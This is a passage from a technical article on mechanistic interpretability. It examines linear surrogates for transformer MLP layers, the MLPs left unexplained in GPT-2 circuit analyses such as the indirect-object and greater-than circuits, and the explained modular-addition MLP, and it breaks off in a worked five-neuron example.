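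The other common measure is perplexity. A language model's loss on a token is −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next, and perplexity is e raised to the average loss. A model that always divided its probability evenly among 20 tokens, including the correct one, would have a perplexity of 20. A 1% rise in perplexity means the average loss rose by about 0.01.

R² shows whether the layer's output is nearly linear on average, and perplexity shows whether the model's predictions get worse. Circuit analysis also requires the particular computation under study to be linear, which neither metric tests.

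### One layer at a time

In the single-author preprint *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted*, Balogh (2026) took six models that use GELU and replaced their MLP layers, one at a time, with fixed linear maps. Balogh fitted each map on 10,000 tokens of Wikipedia text, with λ = 0.01.

| Model | Layers tested | Cheapest layer | Most expensive layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium (345M parameters) | 23 of 24 | +1.6% | +12.3% |
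| GPT-2 Large (774M) | 36 of 36 | +0.38% | +3.7% |
| Pythia-160M | 5 of 12 | +8.6% | +117.9% |
| Pythia-410M | 6 of 24 | +3.1% | +28.6% |
| Pythia-1B | 6 of 16 | +7.4% | +31.7% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 32 of 32 | +1.9% | +513% |

The percentages are increases in perplexity. The table omits GPT-2 Medium's first layer, but Balogh describes replacing it as catastrophic. In Pythia-2.8B, replacing the first layer raised perplexity from about 18 to about 109, while replacing any one of layers 7 to 15 (counting from zero) raised it by less than 4%. Replacing GPT-2 Large's first layer raised perplexity by only 1.77%.

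Balogh suspects that the two families differ because GPT-2 runs attention before the MLP, while Pythia runs both in parallel on the same input, so its MLP has to do more of the computation. No experiment isolates this cause. The small sample may also matter. Pythia-2.8B's residual stream has 2,560 dimensions, so each output coordinate needs 2,561 coefficients, and 10,000 tokens provide only about four data points per coefficient. With more text, some of the linear maps might replace their MLPs with less harm to the model's performance.

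### Using the linear map for some tokens only

Balogh also kept the MLP and used the linear map only for selected tokens. A gate computes s(w·x + c), where x is the layer's input and s is the logistic function, and sends the token to the linear map if the result exceeds 0.5. To train the gate, Balogh measured the increase in loss for each token when the linear map replaced the MLP. Tokens with an increase at or below the median counted as suitable for the linear map.

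In GPT-2, the gates sent 25% to 56% of tokens to the linear map and raised perplexity by less than 1%. But they were poor at distinguishing tokens suited to the linear map from those that weren't. Their AUC, the probability that a gate ranks a random suitable token above a random unsuitable one, was between 0.54 and 0.61, where guessing gives 0.5.

Replacing the MLP with a linear map affects tokens very unevenly. At layer 12 of GPT-2 Medium, the median increase in a token's loss (δ) was 0.003, but the 95th percentile was 0.45, enough to cut the correct token's probability by more than a third. The worst-affected 5% of tokens therefore add at least 0.0225 to the average loss. This is about equal to the total effect of replacing the layer, since Balogh reports a perplexity increase of 1.6% to 2.5% for each of layers 2 to 15. Among the remaining tokens, increases and decreases in loss roughly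 cancel. A gate can therefore prevent much of the damage by keeping the MLP for even some of the worst-affected tokens.

Keeping the perplexity increase under 1% is a weak test, however. A gate that sent a random 40% of tokens to the linear map would raise perplexity by roughly 40% as much as sending every token there, and for most of these layers that is also under 1%. Layer 9 is better evidence that the gate chooses tokens better than chance. Sending a random 35% of tokens to the linear map there would raise perplexity by about 0.6% to 0.9%, whereas the gate lowered it by 0.10%. At 4 of the 23 layers the gated model had lower perplexity than the original, which Balogh takes as a sign that the MLP was overfitting. Gains this small, measured on 12,000 tokens with the best of four gate designs at each layer, could also be noise.

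A token's identity barely predicts whether it needs the MLP's nonlinearity, so a researcher can't reliably choose words for which to treat the MLP as linear. The gates initially seemed to separate function words such as "the" from content words, but 13 features of each token, including its frequency and part of speech, explained at most 1.3% of the variance in δ at the three layers tested. Balogh then listed 221 tokens whose average δ at layer 12 exceeded 0.05. Of the 149 that also appeared in other Wikipedia articles, only 47 still exceeded that threshold, and for 40 the linear map did better than the MLP. The correlation between tokens' average δ in the two samples was 0.04, or −0.06 when the second sample was fiction.

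Balogh concludes that the need for nonlinearity depends entirely on context, which is a stronger claim than the data support. A token needed only ten occurrences to qualify for the list, and one occurrence with a δ of 0.5 is enough to bring the average to 0.05 even if the other nine are zero. Many tokens may have made the list by chance, which would also produce a correlation near zero. Neither context nor the token's embedding is a good guide to which tokens need the MLP. Context predicted δ better at the last layer, with an AUC of 0.605 against 0.567 for the embedding, but at layer 12 the figures were 0.575 and 0.568.

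### Several layers at once

Path expansion through a whole model would require surrogates for all its MLP layers at once, and the effects of replacing single layers don't combine in any simple way. Balogh replaced the MLPs in the twelve middle layers of GPT-2 Medium, each of which raises perplexity by at most 2.5% when replaced alone. If these increases multiplied, the total would be at most 35%. The actual increase was 246%, which 300 steps of fine-tuning reduced to 72%. One likely reason is that each surrogate was fitted to the original model's activations, but the surrogates below it change its input.

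Replacing the layers gradually, with 50 steps of fine-tuning after each, appeared to work much better. Perplexity fell below that of the original model and returned to its original level only at the fifth layer. But Balogh fine-tuned and tested on Wikipedia text, which GPT-2's training data had excluded, so the fine-tuning alone could lower perplexity. In *How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?* (Whipp, 2026), fine-tuning a single original MLP in the smallest GPT-2 for 200 steps lowered perplexity by 20.7 points, from 64.25. A linear surrogate in the same position, with the same fine-tuning, ended only 6.9 points below the start.

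Balogh's largest experiment includes a control of this kind. Balogh replaced the MLPs in four layers of GPT-2 Medium with surrogates, fine-tuned the rest of the model on 118 million tokens, and then trained gates that blend each surrogate's output with that of the original MLP.

| Version of GPT-2 Medium | Change in perplexity on Wikipedia text |
|---|---|
| Four linear layers, no fine-tuning | +17.9% |
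| Four linear layers, fine-tuned | −13.5% |
| Original layers, fine-tuned | −14.8% |
| Blend of linear and original layers, fine-tuned | −17.3% |

Balogh presents the 17.3% gain as confirmation that the nonlinear layers were "actively harmful". But most of the gain comes from fine-tuning, and the purely linear version did slightly worse than the fine-tuned original. The best version still contains the MLPs, so the result shows at most that a model benefits from having both kinds of layer available.

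The surrogates also transferred poorly to other text. On LAMBADA, a set of passages from fiction, the fine-tuned linear model's perplexity was 38.6% higher than the original's. The increase was already 36.7% before any fine-tuning, about twice the increase on Wikipedia text, although Balogh attributes it to fine-tuning on Wikipedia. A map fitted to activations from one kind of text is evidently a worse substitute for the MLP on another. The blended version's perplexity on LAMBADA was still 19.7% higher than the original's.

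### Why whole layers look linear

Earlier studies measured linearity without replacing anything. *Of Non-Linearity and Commutativity in BERT* (2021) scored each component of BERT, an early transformer, by the average cosine similarity between its output and that of a fitted linear map. Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2024), in *Your Transformer is Secretly Linear*, compared the residual stream before and after each whole block, attention included. With the vectors from many tokens as the rows of X and Y, centred and scaled so that each matrix has length 1, their score is

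1 − min_A |XA − Y|².

In GPT, Llama, OPT and BLOOM models, the scores were close to 0.99.

We can learn little about the block from a score like this, because Y is mostly a copy of X. Suppose a block adds a vector that is a tenth as long as the stream and unrelated to it. Setting A to a multiple of the identity matrix, which ignores the block, leaves an error of about 0.01, so the score is at least 0.99. The same would be true if the block added random noise. Razzhigaev and colleagues found that blocks do add comparatively short vectors, and that the scores dropped considerably when they scored only what the block had added. *MLLM-Microscope* (2026), which applies the score to models that process images and text, also includes a version of the score without the residual part.

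Balogh's surrogates predict the MLP's own output, so the copied residual stream can't inflate their fit. But the stream can still keep perplexity low when a surrogate is inaccurate, if the MLP's output is small compared with the rest of the stream.

Average scores also hide exceptions. Razzhigaev and colleagues found that in some layers of OPT-1.3B a few tokens had far larger errors than the rest, and they suggest that such rare cases strongly influence the model's behaviour. *On the Geometric Structure of Layer Updates in Deep Language Models* (Yoo, 2026) gives this some support. Yoo approximated each layer with simple maps fitted to a token's nearest neighbours, then substituted the results into the model. In four Pythia models, the model's predictions tended to change more for tokens with larger errors, with average rank correlations between 0.80 and 0.91, but in DistilGPT-2 the correlation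 was only 0.32. However, larger errors are larger disturbances, so some correlation would appear even if the part the maps miss had no special role.

### When fit and perplexity disagree

Whipp measured R² and perplexity for all 36 MLP layers of three small models (GPT-2, Pythia-160M and llama-160m, which uses SwiGLU). R² ranged from 0.22 to 0.996, often with large jumps between neighbouring layers. It averaged 0.57 in GPT-2, 0.79 in Pythia and 0.59 in llama-160m. GPT-2 and Pythia both use GELU and have the same width and depth, so the activation function doesn't determine how linear a trained layer is. The pattern across layers was nearly the same on a novel and a book of mathematical puzzles as on Wikipedia text.

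By this measure, Pythia's MLPs are the most linear of the three, yet replacing them raises perplexity sharply. Its first layer has an R² of 0.92, and replacing it added 52 points of perplexity. GPT-2's first layer has a lower R², 0.79, but replacing it added only 2.6 points. In llama-160m, the first layer has an R² of 0.96, and replacing it raised perplexity by 76 points from about 41. Later layers can evidently be very sensitive to small errors in early ones.

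R² gives more weight to coordinates with more variance, so a few outlier coordinates can dominate it. The linear surrogate for GPT-2's third layer has an overall R² of 0.996, but the median R² across output coordinates is only 0.16, because nearly all of the overall fit comes from a single direction. In Pythia's first layer the median is 0.89, so that layer is close to linear across most of its output.

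Whipp also tried two layers of TinyLlama-1.1B, a larger SwiGLU model. R² was only 0.04 to 0.07, so the surrogates predicted little more than the layer's average output. Even so, substituting for a layer raised perplexity by just 2.9 to 5.1 points from a base of 19.8. A modest rise in perplexity therefore doesn't show that a layer is linear. The R² values may be too low, because the median coordinate's R² was negative. The best linear map can't do worse than predicting the average, so the sample was probably too small for a model of this width. Whipp treats the result as indicating a direction only.

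A simple correction doesn't recover what the linear map misses. When Whipp added a small set of products of input readings to the map, the median gain in R² was below 0.01.

### Larger models

Studies on running large models more efficiently provide harsher but less controlled tests. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating Large Language Models through Partially Linear Feed-Forward Network*, replaced GELU in the MLP layers of Falcon-7B with a linear function fitted to its inputs and outputs. Accuracy on LAMBADA fell from 75% to zero. Their fit had far less freedom than Balogh's because it approximated the activation function instead of the layer's whole output.

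Hu and colleagues then approximated each neuron separately, using a straight line only over the range where most of its pre-activations fall. In four models of 7 to 40 billion parameters, about 65% of a neuron's pre-activations lay within a fifth of their total range. A predictor identifies neurons outside their linear range and restores their original computation. The method removed 80% of the MLP parameters in a 7-billion-parameter model, with a 10.9% loss of accuracy. Like Balogh's gate, it returns to the nonlinear function when necessary, but it decides separately for each neuron.

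In *Efficient Large Language Model Inference with Neural Block Linearization*, Erdogan, Tonin and Cevher (2025) used least squares to fit linear maps to parts of Mistral-7B, whose MLPs are gated. Replacing eight attention layers lowered average accuracy on eight benchmarks only from 70.2% to 70.0%. Replacing eight entire blocks, including their MLPs, lowered it to 59.4%. Deleting eight blocks lowered it to 56.2%, so the linear maps recovered only about 3 of the 14 points lost by deletion. The experiment suggests that MLPs are much harder to linearize than attention, although it doesn't replace MLPs alone.

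A fitted linear map can perform worse than no map at all. *ReplaceMe* (2025) uses a single linear map to compensate for a run of deleted blocks. *SHIFT-LLM* (2026) reports that in one test on Vicuna-7B, the model performed substantially worse with this map than with the blocks deleted and not replaced. Least squares minimizes the error in the activations, but this does not necessarily reduce the error in the predictions.

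### The computation a circuit has to explain

A surrogate can leave perplexity almost unchanged and still miss the computation that a researcher wants to explain. An example is the earlier imaginary neuron that outputs 0.5 when "Gate" follows "Golden" and zero otherwise. If each of its two conditions holds on 1% of tokens, independently, the best linear fit adds about 0.005 for each condition, so it predicts about 0.01 for the full phrase instead of 0.5. It explains only 2% of the neuron's variance and no longer detects the phrase. But the phrase occurs on only one token in 10,000, so the average loss would hardly change.

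Real MLP layers also matter more for some tokens than for others. In *The Discrete Charm of the MLP* (2026), Balogh deleted the last MLP of the smallest GPT-2, which raised perplexity by 16.9% overall. Balogh then grouped the tokens by how many of seven usually active neurons were on. Perplexity rose by 10.1% on tokens where all seven were on, and by 43.3% on the roughly 2% of tokens where none were. This grouping did not carry over to GPT-2 Medium or Large, but it shows how much an average can understate the effect on the tokens that depend most on the layer.

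To justify replacing an MLP with a linear map in a circuit, a researcher would have to test the map on the prompts the circuit is meant to explain and on the specific predictions involved. Where the map fails as a full replacement, it can still approximate part of the layer's output. In transcoders with a linear bypass, for example, sparse features account for the rest.

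## What circuit analyses leave out when an MLP is a single node

Many circuit analyses of language models leave the original MLP layer running and treat it as a black box, either drawing it as a single node or omitting it from the diagram. This introduces no approximation error, but the circuit doesn't explain what the layer computes. Estimates of how much the circuit leaves out can differ widely depending on whether they use the layer's share of the model's parameters, its share of the arithmetic, the damage from removing it, or its part in a particular behaviour.

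### Share of parameters

In the classic transformer design, with a residual stream of width d, an attention layer has two matrices that compute the attention scores, plus W_V and W_O. Across all heads, each of these four matrices has d² entries, for a total of 4d². The MLP layer has 4d neurons, each with d input weights and d output weights, for a total of 8d². The MLP therefore holds two thirds of the 12d² weights in each block.

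In GPT-2 small, which has 12 blocks and a width of 768, the MLPs contain 57 million of the 85 million weights in the blocks. Their share of the whole model is 46%, because the model has another 39 million weights that represent the vocabulary.

In newer models the share within the blocks is higher, for two reasons. Grouped-query attention lets several heads share the matrices that produce keys (the vectors that attention scores are computed against) and values, so attention needs fewer weights. Gated MLPs, meanwhile, have three matrices instead of two. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) gives the configuration of a recent open-weight model from Meta: a width of 6,656, 32 query heads and 2 key-value heads of dimension 128, and 19,968 neurons per MLP layer. Each layer then has

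- 2 × 6,656 × 4,096 = 54.5 million weights for queries and outputs,
- 2 × 6,656 × 256 = 3.4 million for keys and values,
- 6,656 × 4,096 = 27.3 million for a gate on the attention output,
- 3 × 6,656 × 19,968 = 398.7 million for the MLP.

The size of the attention gate is an inference, but including it brings the 52 layers to the published total of 25.16 billion. *Reviser* (2026) lists the corresponding dimensions for Llama 3 8B, which has 32 query heads, 8 key-value heads and 14,336 neurons per layer.

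| Model | Attention weights per block | MLP weights per block | MLP share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classic design | 4d² | 8d² | 67% |
| Llama 3 8B | 41.9 million | 176.2 million | 81% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 85.2 million | 398.7 million | 82% |

Elhage and colleagues argued in 2021 that an analysis of attention alone would cover even less than the remaining third, because many heads read what MLP layers have written or write what MLP layers will read. One can't fully understand those heads without the MLPs. By the same argument, an attention-only analysis of either newer model would cover less than a fifth of the weights in its blocks.

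Parameter counts measure how much there is to explain, but not how much of it matters for a given behaviour. A neuron that helps recall a single footballer has as many weights as one that is active in every sentence.

### Share of arithmetic

For each token, the model uses every weight in a block once, so the arithmetic that involves weights divides in the same proportions as the parameters. Attention also does some arithmetic without weights. To compute scores and take the weighted average over n positions, the heads need about 2nd further multiplications. In the classic design, the MLP's share is therefore

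8d² / (12d² + 2nd) = 4d / (6d + n).

In GPT-2 small, MLPs account for 66% of the transformer layers' computation on the last token of a 15-token prompt and 55% on the last token of a 1,024-token prompt. The share falls more slowly in Muse Glimmer, from about 80% at 2,048 tokens to 57% at 100,000, because three out of four attention layers attend only to the most recent 2,048 tokens.

In a mixture-of-experts model, the MLPs can account for a much smaller share of the arithmetic than of the parameters. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (2026) counts only the experts that process a given token toward such a model's active parameters. Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B, for example, uses nine of the 257 small MLPs in each layer, or 3.5% of the layer's MLP weights. A researcher explaining one prediction needs only the nine MLPs used at each token, but explaining the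 whole layer requires covering all 257.

### The indirect-object circuit

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) presents one of the best-known circuits in a language model, and all of its nodes are attention heads. The paper studies how GPT-2 small continues prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the correct answer is the indirect object, "Mary". It measures performance by subtracting the logit of the other name from the logit of the correct one. The difference averaged 3.56. A difference of that size makes the correct name about 35 times as likely as the other.

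The circuit has 26 heads, and its main part works in three steps. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John" and signal that the name has occurred before. S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, John) carry this signal to the end of the sentence, where it makes name-mover heads attend less to "John". The name-mover heads then attend mostly to "Mary" and copy that name to the output.

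To find the connections, Wang and colleagues introduced a method called path patching, which measures how one head affects another component. It requires four runs of the model:

1. Run the model on a similar sentence with three unrelated names, and save what every head outputs.
2. Run it on the original sentence, and save what every head outputs.
3. Run the original sentence again with the sending head's output taken from the first run and every other head's output held at its value from the second. Save the input that the receiving component would now get.
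4. Run the original sentence once more, give the receiving component that saved input, and measure the change in the logit difference.

In the third run, the model recomputes its MLP layers, so the sending head's new output can change what the MLPs write, and those changes can also reach the receiving component. Path patching counts this as part of the sending head's direct effect. An arrow between two heads in the circuit diagram can therefore include several layers of nonlinear processing that the diagram doesn't show.

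### What the faithfulness score measures

Wang and colleagues tested the complete circuit by replacing the output of every head outside it with an average over sentences with unrelated names. The remaining model kept 87% of the original logit difference. They call a circuit faithful if it performs the task nearly as well as the whole model.

All 12 MLP layers were running normally during this test, so the score shows that the model can do without most of its other heads, but it doesn't show that the 26 heads are sufficient by themselves. Any node that stays in the circuit contributes fully to the score, whether or not anyone understands it. For example, a "circuit" consisting of the entire model as a single node would score 100% without explaining how the model works.

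Even among attention heads, the circuit with the better score isn't necessarily the better explanation. A simpler circuit without the backup and negative heads came within 0.1 of the model's logit difference, while the full circuit missed by 0.46. But the simpler circuit did worse than the full one when Wang and colleagues removed the same heads from both the circuit and the model and compared the results. The full circuit also failed the hardest version of this test, differing from the model by as much as 3.09 when they searched for the worst set of heads to remove.

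### Removing the MLPs

An appendix to the same paper reports the effect of removing MLP layers, again by substituting averages. Removing the first layer reversed the sign of the logit difference, while removing any other single layer had little effect. But removing all 11 later layers together lowered the logit difference from 3.56 to −1.1, which makes the wrong name about three times as likely as the right one.

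Removing any one of the later MLP layers barely affects performance on the task, but the model can't do the task when all of them are removed. One possible reason is that several MLP layers do overlapping work. Wang and colleagues found this kind of redundancy among attention heads. When they removed all three name-mover heads, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over. Another possible reason is that later heads need the MLPs mainly to keep the residual stream in the form those heads were trained on. The ablation can't distinguish a layer that carries out a step of the algorithm from one that only supports the heads that do, and Wang and colleagues say they do not understand the effect of the MLPs.

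A layer's measured importance also depends on the text used for the test. Removing GPT-2 small's last MLP hardly affected the indirect-object task, but when Balogh deleted the same layer, perplexity on ordinary text rose considerably. The two experiments used different kinds of ablation, so the comparison is rough, but a layer's importance for one behaviour clearly doesn't carry over to every other.

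Recent papers still describe this circuit by its heads. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), which looks for signs of failure on the task in GPT-2 small's internal features, introduces the circuit through the name-mover and S-inhibition heads. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) quotes a GPT-5 answer describing the circuit as "largely attention-driven". That phrase fairly summarizes the diagram, but the original experiments don't show that it is true of the model, because the task fails without the later MLPs.

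### The greater-than circuit

For some behaviours, leaving out the MLPs would remove the main step. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (Hanna, Liu and Variengien, 2023) tests GPT-2 small on sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", which the model should continue with a two-digit number greater than 32. The model's score, the total probability of all valid years minus that of all invalid ones, averaged 81.7%.

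Hanna and colleagues used path patching, treating each MLP layer as a single node. In the patched sentences, the start year ended in "01", so a component that normally favours years after 1732 would favour years after 1701 instead. The resulting circuit has seven heads and the last four MLP layers, numbered 8 to 11. When only the connections in this circuit received the real start year, the score was 72.7%, which they calculated as 89.5% of the original. When everything except the circuit received it, the score was −36.6%.

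The heads attend to the start year and copy it to the end of the sentence. Hanna and colleagues applied the unembedding matrix to each MLP's output to see what the MLPs then do. The outputs of layers 9 and 10 raised the logits of the years after the start year. Layer 11 did much the same but favoured roughly the first 50 of those years, which keeps the predicted war from lasting too long. Layer 8 contributed mainly through the layers above it. Patching its direct path to the logits lowered performance by 14%, while patching its paths through the other MLPs lowered it by 39%.

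The four MLPs among this circuit's eleven nodes carry out the whole comparison. The attention heads move the start year to the position where it is needed, but their weights don't explain why 33 is a good answer and 31 is a bad one.

Hanna and colleagues examined the neurons inside one of these nodes, the layer 10 MLP. Most of its 3,072 neurons had almost no direct effect on the task. No single neuron could make the comparison, because each neuron multiplies a fixed list of logit changes by its activation. A different start year can only scale that list, but the correct cutoff moves with the start year. The combined output of the ten most important neurons formed a rough version of greater-than.

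It remained unclear how these neurons come to be active for the right start years. The start years lay in order in the two directions along which the MLPs' inputs varied most, and the model could plausibly have used that order to compare them, but removing those directions hardly changed its performance. Erasing everything about the start year that a linear method could read from the heads' output lowered the score only to 64.7%. The paper gives no conclusive answer to how the MLPs compute greater-than. Other researchers later studied the same circuit with transcoders in place of the MLPs.

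### Factual recall

In factual recall, the unexplained step is near the start of the model. *Interpreting and Editing Memory in Large Transformer Language Models*, Meng's thesis, reports that interventions on activations traced the recall of facts to a sparse, localizable computation in MLP weights. Bau Lab's *Factual Association*, a set of notes on this research, describes evidence from later experiments that editing weights outside the location found by tracing can also change a fact. The model may therefore store a fact in more places than the one where an intervention works.

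Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) found in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* that attention heads typically extract the requested attribute from the subject's representation, and often encode the mapping from subjects to attributes in their own weights.

In their "Fact Finding" series of 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind isolated the MLPs' part in one narrow case. They asked Pythia-2.8B which sport an athlete plays, using 1,500 athletes from baseball, basketball and American football whose sport the model already knew. They then simplified the model piece by piece until they had three stages:

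- Layers 0 and 1 gather the parts of the athlete's name at its last token.
- MLP layers 2 to 6 convert the combined name into a representation from which a linear map can read the sport.
- An attention head in layer 16 reads the sport and passes it to the output.

The first and last stages were almost entirely linear. Replacing everything from layer 16 onward with a fixed linear map, built from that head's weights and the unembedding, lowered accuracy from 100% to 98%. For athletes with two-token names, the first stage could be reduced to adding one vector for the first name and one for the last name, with a modest loss of accuracy. Each vector comes partly from the model's first MLP layer, but this doesn't complicate the analysis, because in Pythia that layer runs in parallel with the first attention layer and its output depends only on the current token. That output can be listed once for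 each vocabulary entry, like an embedding.

The middle stage can't be linear if the names are ambiguous enough. Suppose Adam Reed and Ben Shaw play basketball, while Adam Shaw and Ben Reed play baseball. A linear map would score each first name and each last name for basketball over baseball, then add the two scores. The two basketball players would have the same combined score as the two baseball players, because both pairs contain the same four names, so the map couldn't rank both basketball players above both baseball players. To get all four right, the model has to respond to combinations of names, just as the "Golden Gate" neuron responds to a combination of words.

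Removing the attention layers from layer 2 onward reduced accuracy only slightly, so the combination happens inside the stack of MLPs. With those layers removed and the simplified extraction step, stopping at layer 6 gave 85% accuracy, and including more MLP layers raised it to as much as 94%. This reduced the problem to a small network made only of MLPs, with a known input and output.

The team was largely unable to explain that network. One hypothesis was that its early layers turn each name into an arbitrary code, which later layers look up. The pure form of this hypothesis was wrong, because the sport became steadily easier to read throughout these early layers. After six or seven person-months of full-time work, the team essentially gave up on finding the mechanism and recommended treating the early layers as a black box.

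### The case for black-box nodes

The Google DeepMind team saw this recommendation as more than an admission of failure. Knowing that one athlete plays basketball does little to help predict another athlete's sport, so a network that memorizes such facts may have no meaningful intermediate steps to find. Nobody expects an explanation of why an embedding matrix holds its particular numbers. Researchers could treat the early MLPs as a larger embedding matrix for names, then study what those layers produce and how later circuits use it.

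A black-box node also shows where a computation happens. Hanna and colleagues' circuit narrowed GPT-2's comparison of years to a few late MLP layers, rather than its attention heads or the entire model, so later researchers knew where to look.

Some behaviours may depend very little on MLPs. Elhage and colleagues report that large models form many induction heads like those in the small attention-only models they studied. The MLPs' large share of the parameters doesn't matter for circuits made up only of attention heads.

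A partial circuit can lead to correct predictions even where MLPs matter. The indirect-object circuit relies on detecting a repeated name, so Wang and colleagues predicted, without an account of the MLPs, that repeating the correct name would make the model err. When they inserted sentences such as "Mary had a good day", the model favored the wrong name 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. Repeating the other name instead produced only 0.4% errors. They acknowledge that someone could have found these examples without the circuit.

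A coarse explanation isn't misleading if its level of detail is clear. Wang and colleagues state that they did not intervene on MLPs, and Hanna and colleagues describe their circuit as coarser than the best accounts of mathematical tasks in toy models.

### The case against them

An MLP treated as a single node may contain the step the analysis was meant to explain. Knowing that MLP layers 9 to 11 in GPT-2 compare two years, for example, reveals little about how they do it. The layers could apply a general method of comparing numbers, or they could store a separate list of acceptable years for each start year. Hanna and colleagues couldn't determine which, and suspected something in between.

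The difference matters for predicting what the model will do on new inputs. Given "The war ended in the year 1732 and started in the year 17", GPT-2 should choose an earlier year, but it uses the same circuit and chooses a later one. It makes the same mistake with years BC, where the numbers should go down. When a sequence of years requires different arithmetic, the model sometimes uses other heads and MLPs altogether. Hanna and colleagues discovered this by running the model on more prompts. The circuit diagram did not show when the MLPs would apply greater-than to the wrong problem.

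The argument that memorized facts have no structure worth explaining is also difficult to check from outside the layers. The Google DeepMind team concede that without knowing the mechanism, it may be hard to verify that one has found every fact the MLPs add. Their answer is to measure how much of the model's performance on representative text the known facts recover. But average performance can hide rare computations, as it did for the linear surrogates, and one of those could matter most. Their argument is also much stronger for lists of athletes than for tasks with rules. A person can state the rule for comparing years in one sentence, so the weights might contain it.

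An explanation with black-box nodes also makes fewer falsifiable predictions. Barez and colleagues cite recent arguments that interpretability research should produce falsifiable claims. The claim "Layer 10 helps to compare the years" predicts the effect of patching layer 10. An account of how the layer's neurons make the comparison would also predict which start years the layer gets wrong and how its output would change after an edit to a particular weight.

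Whether a circuit analysis can treat an MLP as a black box depends on the question. Wang and colleagues mainly wanted to know how information about the names moves through GPT-2, and only attention heads move information between positions. Hanna and colleagues needed to explain the MLPs because they wanted to know how the model does mathematics.

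## A fully explained MLP: modular addition

The most complete explanations of how an MLP does arithmetic are for very small transformers that perform only modular addition. Given two numbers, a and b, from 0 to p − 1, the model must output the remainder when a + b is divided by p. With p = 12, this is addition on a clock, where 10 + 3 = 1.

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained one-layer transformers on this task with p = 113. Their main model had four attention heads and 512 ReLU neurons, and was trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon memorized those pairs, but needed about 10,000 passes over them to get the rest right.

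### Before and after the MLP

The trained model places the numbers on circles. For a whole number n, called a frequency, let ω = 2πn/p. The embedding of a then contains the point (cos ωa, sin ωa), so adding 1 to a rotates the point by n/p of a circle. The model uses five frequencies, and its logit for each answer c is close to a weighted sum of the terms cos(ω(a + b − c)). Each term is largest when c is the correct answer. A wrong answer can make one term nearly as large, but rarely all five. This sum explains 95% of the variance in the logits.

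To produce these logits, the MLP's neurons must supply cos(ω(a + b)) and sin(ω(a + b)) for each frequency. Nanda and colleagues found ten directions in the neurons' activations that match these functions, with 93% to 98% of the variance explained. Keeping only these directions halved the model's loss, and removing them made its predictions worse than guessing.

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, studied a simpler version in which attention always gives both numbers equal weight. The MLP then receives the average of two points on a circle:

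cos(ω(a − b)/2) · (cos(ω(a + b)/2), sin(ω(a + b)/2)).

This vector lies at half the required angle, or directly opposite, and it gets shorter as the two points move apart. The MLP has to double the angle. If it does so perfectly, the logits are proportional to

|cos(ω(a − b)/2)| cos(ω(a + b − c)).

Zhong and colleagues call this the Pizza algorithm and the version without the first factor the Clock algorithm. When they restricted the model to one circle at a time, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in its logits and the Clock formula explained 75%.

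Neither paper derived the doubling from the weights of the ReLU neurons. Nanda and colleagues fitted 433 of the 512 neurons with polynomials in sines and cosines, which describe what each neuron outputs but not how ReLU produces it. Zhong and colleagues pointed out that |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t, and two ReLU neurons can compute an absolute value. But in a related network whose weights they listed, 44 neurons were used for a single circle. They summed these neurons' effects numerically and found that the total followed a cosine of the doubled angle. This confirmed that the neurons double the angle, but it did not explain why their weights have that effect.

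### From a sum over neurons to an integral

Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, filled this gap for models with constant attention. Their main model has p = 59, 512 neurons and four frequencies: 12, 18, 21 and 22. Nearly every neuron works mainly with one frequency. Apart from a scale factor, its pre-activation is

½[cos(ωa + φ) + cos(ωb + φ)] = cos(ω(a − b)/2) cos(ω(a + b)/2 + φ),

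where the phase φ differs from neuron to neuron. The neuron's effect on the logit of answer c is its activation times another cosine, cos(ωc + ψ). In the trained model, ψ is almost exactly 2φ.

The factor cos(ω(a − b)/2) is the same for every neuron of a given frequency. Its size can move outside the ReLU, because multiplying ReLU's input by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number. The neurons of one frequency therefore contribute

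|cos(ω(a − b)/2)| Σ_i w_i ReLU(±cos(ω(a + b)/2 + φ_i)) cos(ωc + 2φ_i)

to the logit of c. The sign ± is that of cos(ω(a − b)/2), and w_i combines the sizes of neuron i's input and output weights.

This sum has the form that numerical methods use to estimate the area under a curve. Put the neurons in order of their phases, and treat each as a rectangle whose width is w_i and whose height is the rest of its term. If the rectangles cover the circle, their total area approximates an integral that has an exact value:

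∫ ReLU(±cos(ω(a + b)/2 + φ)) cos(ωc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(ω(a + b − c)),

with φ running from −π to π. To see why, write θ for ω(a + b)/2 + φ. The second cosine becomes cos(2θ − ω(a + b − c)), which expands into

cos 2θ cos(ω(a + b − c)) + sin 2θ sin(ω(a + b − c)).

ReLU(cos θ) has the same value at θ and −θ, so the sine term integrates to zero. The remaining term is cos(ω(a + b − c)) times the integral of ReLU(cos θ) cos 2θ, which is ⅔. The ± sign makes no difference, since adding π to θ changes the sign of cos θ but leaves cos 2θ unchanged.

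Without ReLU, neurons with these weights would contribute nothing to the answer, because the integral of cos θ cos 2θ over a full circle is zero. ReLU cuts off the negative half of the cosine. The remaining shape contains a wave at twice the original frequency, which the output weights pick out.

### An example with five neurons

This example uses p = 7, a single frequency n = 1, and the sum 5 + 4, whose correct answer is 2. Five neurons have evenly spaced phases and equal widths of 2π/5, or about 1.257. The pre-activations in the table include the factor cos(ω(a − b)/2), which is 0.901.

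| Phase | Pre-activation | Activation | Output weight for answer 2 | Area of rectangle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | −0.562 | 0 | −0.223 | 0 |
| 72° | 0.496 | 0.496 | −0.393 | −0.245 |
| 144° | 0.869 | 0.869 | 0.858 | 0.937 |
| 216° | 0.040 | 0.040 | −0.996 | −0.051 |
| 288° | −0.844 | 0 | 0.753 | 0 |

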